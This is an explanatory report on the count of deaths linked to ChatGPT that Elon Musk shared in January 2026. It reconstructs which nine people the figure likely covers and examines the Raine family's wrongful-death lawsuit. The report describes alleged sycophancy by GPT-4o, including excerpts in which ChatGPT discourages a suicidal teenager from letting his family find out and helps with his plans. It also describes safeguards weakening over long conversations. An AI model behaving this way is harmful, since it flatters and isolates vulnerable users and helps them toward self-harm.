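# The nine deaths attributed to ChatGPT in the post Elon Musk shared in January 2026

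## The post, Musk's warning and Altman's reply

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies fluently to typed or spoken messages. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by January 2026 almost a billion people were using it, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By then several families had sued the company over the deaths of relatives who had spent long hours talking with ChatGPT, and newspapers had reported other such deaths.

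On 20 January 2026, Elon Musk shared a post about these deaths on X, the social network he owns. The post, written by an account called DogeDesigner, put the number of deaths at nine but named none of the dead. Musk added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." Altman replied within hours, and their quarrel spread the number worldwide.

The lawsuits have multiplied since. In September, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported that thirty new ones concerned a single event, the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. The January count of nine deaths therefore reflects a much smaller public record.

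### GPT-4o and the words of the lawsuits

ChatGPT's replies come from trained neural networks called models, which OpenAI replaces as it builds new ones. Most of the lawsuits blame GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024 and retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, a few weeks after Musk's warning.

Critics most often fault GPT-4o for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when the user is wrong or unwell. Developers can cause this unintentionally if they train a model to give the replies people rate highly and people rate agreement highly. OpenAI acknowledged a bad case in late April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after releasing it. The company called the model's behaviour "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to the legal magazine Lawdragon (2026) in a profile of an attorney who sues technology firms.

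That admission covers only one update. OpenAI withdrew that update but kept GPT-4o itself in service, with its supportive manner. According to Lawdragon, the company had built that manner into the default personality to make ChatGPT feel more "intuitive and effective". A family that blames sycophancy for a death months before or after that week in April cannot rely on the withdrawn update and has to show that the model was sycophantic at the time.

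OpenAI's models also have safeguards, which are training, filters and warnings meant to stop harmful replies and point users to help, such as a crisis line. The best evidence of whether they worked for a particular person is the chat log, the saved record of that person's ChatGPT conversations, but outsiders seldom see a whole log. Much of what the public knows comes from passages that a family's lawyers picked for a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. A complaint sets out the plaintiff's allegations before any court has tested them. Most of the complaints over these deaths open wrongful death suits, civil claims in which a family or estate argues that someone's fault or defective product caused a death. Their allegations are neither admissions by OpenAI nor findings by a court, a medical examiner or the police.

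### What DogeDesigner wrote, and what others made of it

DogeDesigner, an account that Asianet Newsable described as a "crypto-focused influencer", posts under the handle @cb_doge. The Free Press Journal's *‘Don’t Let Your Loved Ones Use ChatGPT’* reproduced the post's wording. After the word "BREAKING", DogeDesigner wrote that ChatGPT had "now been linked" to "9 deaths tied to its use", and that in five cases its interactions "are alleged to have led to death by suicide", "including teens and ...".

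The post is worded more carefully than its reception would suggest. DogeDesigner claimed only a link between ChatGPT and the nine deaths, and used the stronger phrase "led to" for just five of them, preceded by the word "alleged". DogeDesigner didn't say how the other four people died or whether anyone holds ChatGPT responsible, and gave no dates or source. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Leading to Deaths?* reported that Forbes found no independent source cited in either the post or Musk's repost and could not verify the figures. This is a problem with the sourcing, and it leaves open whether nine publicly reported deaths fit the description, and which they would be.

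News outlets then restated the sentence, mostly in firmer terms. NDTV (2026), the Indian broadcaster, said the post alleged that the chatbot "had caused nine deaths" since its release in 2022. DogeDesigner had not used the word "caused" or given a date. The date may be the more misleading addition, because it makes a loose tally look like a full count over a known period, from which one could calculate a rate. *Sam Altman Slams Elon Musk, Tesla Over Autopilot Crash Deaths* (Shaikh, 2026) described a post that claimed the model was "responsible for multiple deaths". LatestLY kept the word "allegedly" but wrote of nine deaths "along with five alleged suicides", which a hasty reader would add up to fourteen deaths.

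The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* included a murder-suicide among the nine deaths. DogeDesigner's sentence does not mention one, and the detail may have come from something Musk had posted a day earlier. Even The Free Press Journal, which quoted the sentence and called the allegations unproven, described the post as being about ongoing lawsuits. The number plausibly came from those lawsuits, but DogeDesigner had not mentioned them.

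### Musk's part in it

Musk published the earlier post on Monday 19 January. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Pushes for AI Law* (2026) explained that he was responding to a *Times* report about the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg in Connecticut the previous August. He called the case "diabolical" and wrote that ChatGPT "convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide". He added that, to be safe, AI must seek the truth and "not pander to delusions". "Convinced" is a much stronger claim about cause than DogeDesigner's "linked", and Musk stated it as fact about a case that no court had tried.

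Musk also had a stake in ChatGPT's reputation. He founded xAI in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT for users. He and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015, when it was a non-profit laboratory, and he left its board in 2018 after a dispute over control. By January 2026 he was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for up to $134 billion. He alleged that OpenAI had defrauded him by becoming a for-profit business after taking around $38 million of his money, which by NDTV's account was roughly 60 per cent of its early funding. A judge had recently set jury selection for late April. OpenAI had published a blog post the week before, calling Musk's conduct a "strategy of harassment" meant to help his own AI company.

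Musk lost that case in May 2026, according to Outlook Business' *'Homeboy, You're Obsessed With Me'* (2026). In July, Fortune (2026) was still covering the accusations he and Altman traded.

Musk's motive as a rival does not make the figure of nine deaths wrong. Competitors have good reason to look for real faults in each other's products, and sometimes they find them. But Musk shared the figure with an enormous audience without offering any evidence of his own for it.

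### Altman's reply

Altman replied on X the same day. He accused Musk of inconsistency, saying that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and now complained that it was too relaxed. He wrote that some of its almost a billion users "may be in very fragile mental states" and that OpenAI felt a "huge responsibility" towards them. He called the cases "tragic and complicated situations" that deserved respect, and said it was hard to protect vulnerable users while keeping the guardrails loose enough for everyone else to benefit from the tool.

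In the text that IBTimes UK printed, Altman neither disputes nor accepts the number nine, and he does not discuss any particular death. The words "oversimplified and misleading", which one news report attributed to him, do not appear there. His remark about scale hints at an argument he did not make, that among so many users, some will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them. That argument is serious, but it cannot be used to establish what happened in any one conversation.

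Altman used the rest of his reply to criticize Musk in turn. "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot," he wrote, referring to the Tesla system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. He said he had once ridden in a car using it, and his first thought had been that it was far from safe to release. He also mentioned "some of the Grok decisions" without saying which, and ended by suggesting that Musk was guilty of what he accused others of.

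Altman gave no source for his figure of "more than 50" deaths either. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had published a lower number for a period that ended in August 2023. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, 29 of them fatal. Of the fatal crashes, four left too little data to judge, four were the fault of another vehicle, seven were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it was not fully engaged, and one involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system. The remaining thirteen, all frontal collisions, caused fourteen deaths. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, reported "at least 13" fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver "played an apparent role". Wider public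 tallies, which include court cases, press reports and later years, had reached sixty-five reported deaths by October 2025, so Altman's figure is plausible as a looser kind of count. NDTV mixed the two kinds of count when it set his claim beside a 2024 report that had "linked" Autopilot to nearly 1,000 crashes, since NHTSA had set aside about half of those crashes.

### Four meanings of "linked"

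A count of deaths "linked" to a product can mean several things, and the evidence needed differs a great deal between them.

At its weakest, "linked" means only that someone used ChatGPT before dying. A woman who asks it for a soup recipe on Monday and dies of a stroke on Wednesday meets that test. Nobody would report her death as linked to ChatGPT, but there must be many such deaths among almost a billion users. Regulators sometimes count mere use on purpose. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer must report a fatal crash if driver assistance was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it, whatever the cause. The aim is to collect reports broadly and investigate afterwards, and NHTSA warns that the resulting counts are not adjusted for the distance cars have driven. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) pointed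 out that nobody outside Tesla can make that adjustment for its cars, because the company does not publish mileage figures that others can audit. DogeDesigner's count follows no rule. Deaths enter a tally like that when a family, a lawyer or a reporter makes them public, and many never will be.

"Linked" can also mean that the person discussed the death with ChatGPT, for instance by confiding suicidal thoughts. A chat log is almost enough to establish this, but the effect of the conversation is harder to determine. The same log may contain replies that urged the user to call a crisis line and, weeks later, replies that went along with the user's despair. People also confide in a chatbot, much as they might in a diary, about decisions that have other causes.

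A claim that ChatGPT contributed to a death goes further. It means that the conversations made the death more likely or brought it closer, alongside whatever else was happening in the person's life. Judging it requires the chat log, the person's medical history, accounts from friends and relatives, and knowledge of the person's situation before the conversations began. Careful readers could still disagree after seeing all of this evidence.

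The strongest meaning is that ChatGPT caused the death, and that the person would have lived if the conversations had gone differently or never taken place. No document records what would have happened otherwise. A jury can decide the question under its own rules of proof, and researchers can look for patterns across many users, but a chat log alone will rarely be enough to settle it.

One of these can apply without all the ones below it. Months of replies that confirm a delusion could contribute to a death even if neither suicide nor violence ever came up in the chat. The person who dies also need not be the person who used ChatGPT, as when a user kills someone else. "Tied to its use" is vague enough to cover both situations.

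Taken literally, DogeDesigner's sentence means only that nine deaths had some connection with ChatGPT use, and that in five of them somebody alleged the conversations led to suicide. Musk's "convinced" and NDTV's "caused" belong with the strongest meaning. NHTSA could move from a loose count to a stricter one because its investigators had a list of crashes and, for many of them, video and data from the car. DogeDesigner supplied no list, so testing the nine deaths in the same way would first require identifying who died.

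## Which nine deaths the number refers to

Both of DogeDesigner's figures had appeared together in an article published about two months before the post. In *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*, written for the technology news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré counted five suicides in the lawsuits against OpenAI and "nine publicly-reported deaths" tied to ChatGPT in all. She was comparing ChatGPT with "Charged Lemonade", a highly caffeinated drink sold by the restaurant chain Panera. Panera had decided by May 2024 to drop the drink, after customers and families sued over at least two deaths and a heart injury, while OpenAI had announced no plan to withdraw ChatGPT. Dupré gave the total of nine in a single sentence and did not list the people who had died.

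The wording matches, as do the numbers. Her headline describes ChatGPT as "Now Linked" to deaths, and the post, as IBTimes UK printed it, opens with the claim that ChatGPT "has now been linked" to them. She wrote of deaths "tied specifically to ChatGPT", and DogeDesigner of deaths "tied to its use". Both introduce the suicides with "in five cases", though DogeDesigner used a numeral. She added that two of the five were teenagers and the others ranged from their early twenties to middle age, which DogeDesigner could have shortened to "including teens and adults".

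None of these phrases is unusual by itself, but two matching totals and this much shared wording are unlikely to be a coincidence. The Futurism article is therefore the likely source, though nobody has proved it, and DogeDesigner may have taken the numbers from someone else's summary of the article.

If the article was the source, DogeDesigner's post on X left out two qualifications. Harrison Dupré had made clear that the five suicides were the ones in lawsuits, and she had called the nine deaths "publicly-reported", which implies that there could be others.

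### How old the figures were

In the article, she wrote that OpenAI was facing eight lawsuits "as of last week". The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), a law firm, had announced seven of them on Thursday 6 November 2025 with a partner organisation, the Tech Justice Law Project. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, had brought the eighth on 26 August, and Fortune (2025) covered it the next day. The article therefore most likely came out between 10 and 16 November, nine to ten weeks before DogeDesigner posted its figures under the word "BREAKING".

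By 20 January both figures were out of date. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued on 11 December over her killing by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg's own estate sued on 29 December, according to *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, an announcement by its law firm, Hagens Berman. The first case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the second on whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide, according to the Daily Journal (2026), a legal newspaper. In January a mother sued over the suicide of her 40-year-old son. By the day of the post, the lawsuits involved at least seven suicides.

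The total had also grown to at least eleven by 20 January. The 40-year-old's death became public only after the article appeared, and the press reported ChatGPT's connection with a 19-year-old's fatal overdose in January. DogeDesigner's numbers fit the public record of mid-November much better than the record on the day of the post.

### Other counts from the same months

The count of five suicides is more useful for tracing the source than the count of nine deaths. A full list of the dead includes more than five suicides, because several people whose families had not sued also died by suicide. The count is exactly five only if it is limited to suicides in lawsuits, and only between 6 November, when four families sued together, and 29 December, when Soelberg's estate also sued. Many reporters must have counted five in those weeks, but the Futurism article is the only one known to give both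 five suicides and nine deaths.

Other tallies from the period do not match the figure of nine. BOOM's *The AI Chatbot Death Toll Is Mounting* (2025) covered the November lawsuits under a heading that described ChatGPT as "on trial for seven deaths". There were seven lawsuits, but three of them were filed by users who were still alive.

Information for Practice's *‘ChatGPT Psychosis’* (2025) quotes a *New York Times* investigation that found nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Misreading the hospitalizations as deaths could produce the figure of nine, but it would not explain the five suicides, because the investigation counted only three deaths in all.

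A website called LLMDeathCount.com is harder to rule out. It lists deaths that its makers blame on chatbots of every brand, and it was circulating by late 2025, when brianpeiris shared it on the discussion network Lemmy in the post *LLMDeathCount.com*. According to an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the site listed 23 deaths in early 2026 and attributed 16 of them to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT count may well have stood at nine at some point that winter. But the site counts deaths whether or not anyone has sued, so a version with nine ChatGPT deaths would probably have shown more than five suicides.

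The Independent included a murder-suicide among the nine deaths, and the Futurism tally also lists it. This overlap is weak support, since The Independent may have taken the case from Musk's earlier post.

### The eight people in the article

Harrison Dupré named only three of the dead, but the lawsuits identify five more. One is Adam Raine, who died on 11 April 2025. According to 404 Media, his death became public through his parents' complaint and a *New York Times* report. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that four of the people in the seven suits filed on 6 November had died by suicide. California Insider's *Suicides and Delusions* names them as Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. These four and Raine match Harrison Dupré's description of two teenagers and three adults aged 23 to 48.

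The three deaths she named came from newspaper reports. Alex Taylor, 35, had bipolar disorder and died in what she called "suicide by cop", a death in which someone provokes the police into shooting them. The other two were Soelberg and his mother. She wrongly wrote that Soelberg shot his mother. Police described a different kind of killing, and CBS News, citing a local paper, reported that the death was officially ruled a homicide caused by other injuries. The mistake does not affect the total, but it suggests that she was summarising other people's reports from memory or in haste, in which case the total could be off by one.

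### The ninth death

Five deaths in lawsuits and three from newspapers make eight. The caption under the article's photograph also refers to "at least eight deaths". The article repeats a doctor's remark that ChatGPT's known deaths were four times those of the lemonade, and four times the lemonade's two deaths is eight. Only one sentence in the article gives the total as nine.

There are two possible explanations. Someone at Futurism may have remembered another case late and changed the total without changing the caption or the comparison, or the nine may be a slip that DogeDesigner repeated. The comparison is poor evidence for a slip, because the doctor may have rounded down from four and a half. The caption fits both explanations, since nine is also "at least eight".

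If a ninth person was meant, the best candidate is Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had set ChatGPT up as a therapist called Harry and who died by suicide in early February 2025. This is an inference, as the article does not mention her. Her death was public by then. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1190* records that her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about it in the *New York Times* in August 2025. Futurism had also summarised the essay, in Tangermann's *Woman Kills Herself After Talking to OpenAI’s AI Therapist*. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents decided not to sue, which explains why she would belong in the nine but not in the five.

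Harrison Dupré wrote that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* had revealed more deaths, "including" those of Taylor, Soelberg and Adams. She gave these three as examples, so she may have counted Rottenberg without naming her. Rottenberg's death could be another one known from one of the two papers, if her mother's essay counts as the paper's reporting.

Other candidates for the ninth death fit less well. Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, killed himself in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 as his bomb was about to go off, and police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information for the attack. That was public knowledge all year, but the article is about people harmed psychologically by long conversations with a chatbot, and nobody had said that of him. A woman whose husband killed her in Maine in February 2025 fits the theme better. A state forensic psychologist testified that the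 husband had used ChatGPT for up to fourteen hours a day and believed his wife had become part machine. But she could be the ninth only if Futurism had learned of that testimony by mid-November, and there is no sign that it had.

Rottenberg is therefore the most likely ninth person, though the evidence for including her is much weaker than for the other eight. Even if the figure of nine was originally a mistake, it is defensible with her death counted, because the press had linked at least nine deaths to ChatGPT by mid-November 2025.

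### The nine deaths on this reconstruction

The table lists the nine deaths in chronological order. Official rulings on the manner of death are public for Adams and Soelberg. For the other seven, the entry is based on what families, their lawyers and reporters have said.

| Name | Age | Died in 2025 | Manner of death | How the link with ChatGPT became public | Lawsuit by 20 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
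| Sophie Rottenberg (inferred) | 29 | February | Suicide | Mother's essay in the *New York Times*, August 2025 | No |
| Adam Raine | 16 | April | Suicide | Parents' lawsuit and *New York Times* report, August 2025 | Yes |
| Alex Taylor | 35 | April | Killed by police, reported as "suicide by cop" | *New York Times* report, June 2025 | No |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | June | Suicide | Lawsuit, November 2025 | Yes |
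| Zane Shamblin | 23 | July | Suicide | Lawsuit, November 2025 | Yes |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | August | Suicide | Lawsuit, November 2025 | Yes |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | August | Suicide | Lawsuit, November 2025 | Yes |
| Suzanne Adams | 83 | August | Homicide | *Wall Street Journal* report, August 2025 | Yes |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | 56 | August | Suicide | *Wall Street Journal* report, August 2025 | Yes |

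Seven of the nine died by suicide, or eight if Taylor is included, although someone who read only DogeDesigner's sentence would think that just five did. Adams is the only one whose death was plainly not a suicide, and the lawsuit over it concerns her son's conversations with ChatGPT, not her own.

The count of five is too low because it depends on which families had sued by mid-November. Rottenberg's parents had chosen not to, and Soelberg's estate had not yet done so. The Tech Justice Law Project was involved in all eight suits, so the figure is close to a count of deaths in one organisation's cases. The difference between five and nine therefore doesn't show that four people died of something else.

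Raine and Lacey were the only minors. The other seven ranged in age from 23 (Shamblin) to 83 (Adams), so the phrase "teens and adults" is accurate.

All nine people died between early February and August 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. One possible reason the count includes no earlier deaths is that ChatGPT, or the way people used it, had changed by 2025. All nine deaths came after the release of GPT-4o.

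But the dates on which the deaths became public suggest that much of the pattern may reflect when reporters and lawyers were looking for such cases. The press had connected five of these people with ChatGPT by the end of August 2025. The other four became public together on 6 November, when the law firms announced their suits, although none of the nine had died since August. Reporters and lawyers were looking for such cases more actively in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. A recent death is also easier to trace to a chatbot than one from 2023, if only because relatives may still have the person's computer and a reason to open it. Rottenberg's family learned of her conversations months after she died, NPR reported, when her best friend visited and asked to see her laptop.

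## The suicide of Adam Raine and the first lawsuit

Adam Raine's parents, like Sophie Rottenberg's, found their child's conversations with ChatGPT only after the death. Adam was 16 and lived in southern California with his parents, Matthew and Maria, and three siblings. He loved basketball, practised martial arts and hoped to become a doctor. The *New York Times* reported that he became withdrawn towards the end of his life, after losing his place on the school team and moving to online classes because of illness. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025.

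His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices and found months of messages. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco, becoming the first family to bring a wrongful death suit against the company. Their *Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. Four treat ChatGPT as a faulty product, alleging that OpenAI designed it badly and failed to warn users of its dangers. The Raines make each allegation twice, once as negligence and once under strict liability, which does not require proof that a company was careless. The other three claims concern unfair business practices, the family's own loss, and the losses Adam suffered before he died. The Raines want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

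### Seven months of messages

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. In October he studied California's driving rules with it. He asked which universities were hardest to get into and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine.

Late that autumn he began telling ChatGPT that he was lonely and anxious, and that he felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked if he wanted to say more. The Raines object that ChatGPT kept him talking when it should have suggested professional help. In December he wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

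The Raines allege that from January, ChatGPT answered Adam's questions about suicide methods in detail, sometimes adding a crisis line. According to his messages to ChatGPT, he attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April, and nobody else knew of the attempts. After one attempt, ChatGPT warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention, but after another it suggested how to hide a visible injury.

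Of the published messages, those of 27 March show most clearly how a different reply from ChatGPT might have changed what happened. Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT replied that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to. It offered to help him work out whom he could safely talk to, or to keep the matter "just here, just us". If these excerpts are accurate, Adam was thinking of asking for rescue two weeks before he died, and ChatGPT advised him against it. Nobody can know whether he would have left the evidence, or whether his family could then have saved him.

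The Raines also allege that ChatGPT worked to displace Adam's family. They quote a reply telling him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, printed Adam's preceding message, in which he wrote that his brother was "friends with what I show him". ChatGPT was repeating Adam's own thought in warmer language, which looks more like sycophancy than a plan to isolate him, though the effect on a lonely teenager could have been the same.

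According to the Raines, ChatGPT discussed plans for a "beautiful suicide" with Adam on 6 April when it should have refused. A few days later, he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them survival and offered to help him write them a letter. On the last night, he sent a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT answered technical questions about them. One reply mentioned a date in August he had earlier given for his death, so ChatGPT may have treated the danger as months away. His mother found his body a few hours later.

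### The counts from the moderation system

OpenAI runs a separate moderation system that scores ChatGPT messages and images for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. The Raines say most of the following numbers come from OpenAI's systems.

| Measure | Number in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages the system flagged for self-harm | 377 |
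| Flagged messages scoring above 50 per cent confidence | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 90 per cent confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Average daily use, March 2025 | 3.7 hours |

The sixfold gap between ChatGPT's mentions of suicide and Adam's is inflated by the length of ChatGPT's replies and by its referrals to suicide hotlines, each of which counts as a mention. Adam's message about his brother, for example, ran to about thirty words and drew a reply of 384. The rise in flagged messages is better evidence that he was getting worse, although some of it would have come from heavier use alone, since his daily use grew from under an hour in December to nearly four hours in March.

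The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems scored Adam's messages in real time and that the company did nothing about the results. But they sued before OpenAI had to hand over internal records, and the scores may have come from their lawyers, who could have run his saved messages through OpenAI's moderation tool for outside developers after his death. If so, the scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but they wouldn't prove that any person or system at the company had flagged the messages while he was alive.

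According to the Raines, the moderation tool scored the last photograph zero for self-harm risk. This suggests that the system failed to detect the risk on the final night, rather than that it ignored a warning. Yet ChatGPT's reply to Adam's next messages showed that it had recognized what he was describing.

### The changes to ChatGPT's rules

In October 2025 the family added a history of OpenAI's written rules to the case. According to Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. The Model Spec instructed ChatGPT to give users with mental health troubles room to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis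 resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care in risky situations.

The Raines conclude that OpenAI replaced a flat ban on discussing suicide with an instruction to keep talking. The passages they quote support only part of this. The 2022 rule covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, which someone who writes "I feel suicidal" is not asking for. The later rules still forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable self-harm. If ChatGPT gave Adam detailed help with methods, it broke the OpenAI rules in force in 2025 and would have broken the 2022 rules too.

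The claim is stronger where it concerns the instruction never to leave the conversation. A chatbot that must keep talking to a suicidal person without ever making things worse has to get every reply right, for months if necessary. But someone who has just confided a suicidal thought may feel rejected if the chatbot refuses to continue. In September 2025 a group of clinicians proposed a middle course in an open letter that the Raines cite. ChatGPT would answer any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and would direct them to someone they trust or to 988, the US crisis line. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while carrying on the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement".

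It is also unclear how much the February revision changed ChatGPT in practice. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and editing it does not by itself retrain a model. The Raines point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, but he might have written more under any rules as his crisis worsened. To connect the revision to the replies he received, the family would need OpenAI's records of when and how it changed GPT-4o.

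### The admission about long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post called *Helping people when they need it most*. Watwe (2025), in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, reported that the company hoped to refine how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. OpenAI also admitted in the post that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

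The training stays intact during a chat because the model's internal settings don't change, but the text it works from gets longer. ChatGPT composes each reply from the conversation so far and whatever its memory feature has saved about the user. That feature was on by default, and Adam left it on. A likely explanation for the weakness is that a long, intimate history shifts the replies towards its own tone, and the model's training on how to handle an alarming message has less influence than it would at the start.

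The Raines found evidence of the problem in test results that OpenAI published in August 2025. On a test about self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent when testers asked it a single question and 73.5 per cent in dialogues of several turns. The dialogues may have been harder in other ways, so length may not account for the whole drop. But a perfect score on single questions was a poor guide to how the model would behave with someone who talked to it for hours a day.

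These results complicate another of the family's allegations, that Altman moved up GPT-4o's release to beat a Google launch by one day and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. If OpenAI was testing with single questions, more weeks of the same tests might still have missed the weakness.

OpenAI made a general admission and did not say that its safeguards had weakened in Adam's conversations. It wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time" but gave no date. The Raines' claim that the company failed to warn users would be much stronger if it knew before April 2025 than if it found out that summer.

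By October the Raines had grown wary of the admission. They now call the focus on long conversations a distraction from the rule changes, and allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If the full logs confirm this, conversation length cannot fully explain the lack of warnings.

### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company mainly argued that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

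OpenAI responded to the allegation that ChatGPT coached Adam towards suicide by saying that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". The family does not dispute that he received such messages. In a *New York Times* story archived by the AI Incident Database, his father recalled seeing them repeatedly in the chats. The *Washington Post* later analysed account data shared by the family's lawyers. According to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, the *Post* counted 74 suicide warnings. Both numbers could be right, since OpenAI's category includes advice to talk to a trusted person.

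Even a hundred referrals are hard to interpret without knowing what followed each one. The Raines say ChatGPT repeatedly mentioned a crisis line and then continued discussing the subject. If OpenAI's number is close to 100, there were also nearly four flagged messages for every referral. Matthew Raine argues that referrals were the wrong response altogether. The Independent quotes him saying that his son needed "an immediate, 72-hour whole intervention".

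OpenAI also answered that Adam's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. The complaint supports this, because it quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This long history makes it more plausible that he would have died without ChatGPT. But it also means that bad replies could have harmed him more easily, and he had lived with such thoughts for about five years before the spring of 2025.

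OpenAI added that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service. If so, ChatGPT's answers about methods may have made less difference than the Raines believe. This is a weaker defense of ChatGPT's advice against letting his family find out, since a website with information about suicide would not have discussed his mother with him.

According to the company, Adam had also reached out to people he trusted and said they ignored him. This seems to fit an episode in the complaint, in which he told ChatGPT that he had tried to let his mother see an injury and that she had said nothing. The Raines cite the episode because of ChatGPT's reply, "You're not invisible to me". Adam's message records how the moment felt to him but cannot establish what his mother saw or understood.

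OpenAI's last main argument was that Adam broke its terms of service, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reported that the company also cited a term that prohibits bypassing protective measures. Both sides accept that Adam got past some safeguards, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT's replies showed him how. Their lawyer Jay Edelson said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

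A breach of the terms might limit what OpenAI owes the family, which is for a court to decide, but it doesn't affect whether the replies made his death more likely. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Model Spec, which shows that OpenAI expected suicidal people to write to ChatGPT and told it to listen to them.

Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* printed a longer statement from Edelson. He objected that OpenAI's answer did not address several matters, including the two rule changes and ChatGPT's advice that Adam not tell his parents. He also said OpenAI and Altman had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

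### Parental controls and other changes

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about five months after Adam died. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set the hours when ChatGPT is available, and decide whether it can use past chats. OpenAI said it could also notify parents if ChatGPT detected signs of potential harm.

The Raines dismiss the controls as superficial because they are optional and a teenager can open an account without a parent's consent. They also allege that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. This conflicts with OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), which again states that parents receive safety notifications but gives no figures on how reliably they work. For Adam, an alert would have mattered more than a time limit, since his parents did not know about the attempts, but it would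 have reached them only if they had already linked their account to his.

OpenAI was also introducing a system that estimates whether a user is under 18, so that ChatGPT can treat minors differently. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16, in which case the company may not have needed an estimate for him.

In the February update, OpenAI also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which should expose failures that single questions miss. It planned to let adults name a trusted contact who would be notified if the user might need support. As of December 2025, OpenAI did not refer users at risk of suicide to the police, citing their privacy, but it might refer users who threatened others.

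OpenAI was loosening some restrictions at the same time. On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its limits in most cases. The Raines quote this as evidence that its priorities had not changed. The later measures don't prove that the version of ChatGPT Adam used was defective, but the parental alerts suggest that OpenAI could have built something similar earlier.

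### What the public can read

Most of what is public about Adam's conversations is excerpts chosen by one side or the other. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accused the family of quoting "selective portions of his chats" and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. In a December update, OpenAI wrote that the Raines wanted only part of the transcripts to stay sealed, so the family appears willing to let people read much more than its lawyers have quoted.

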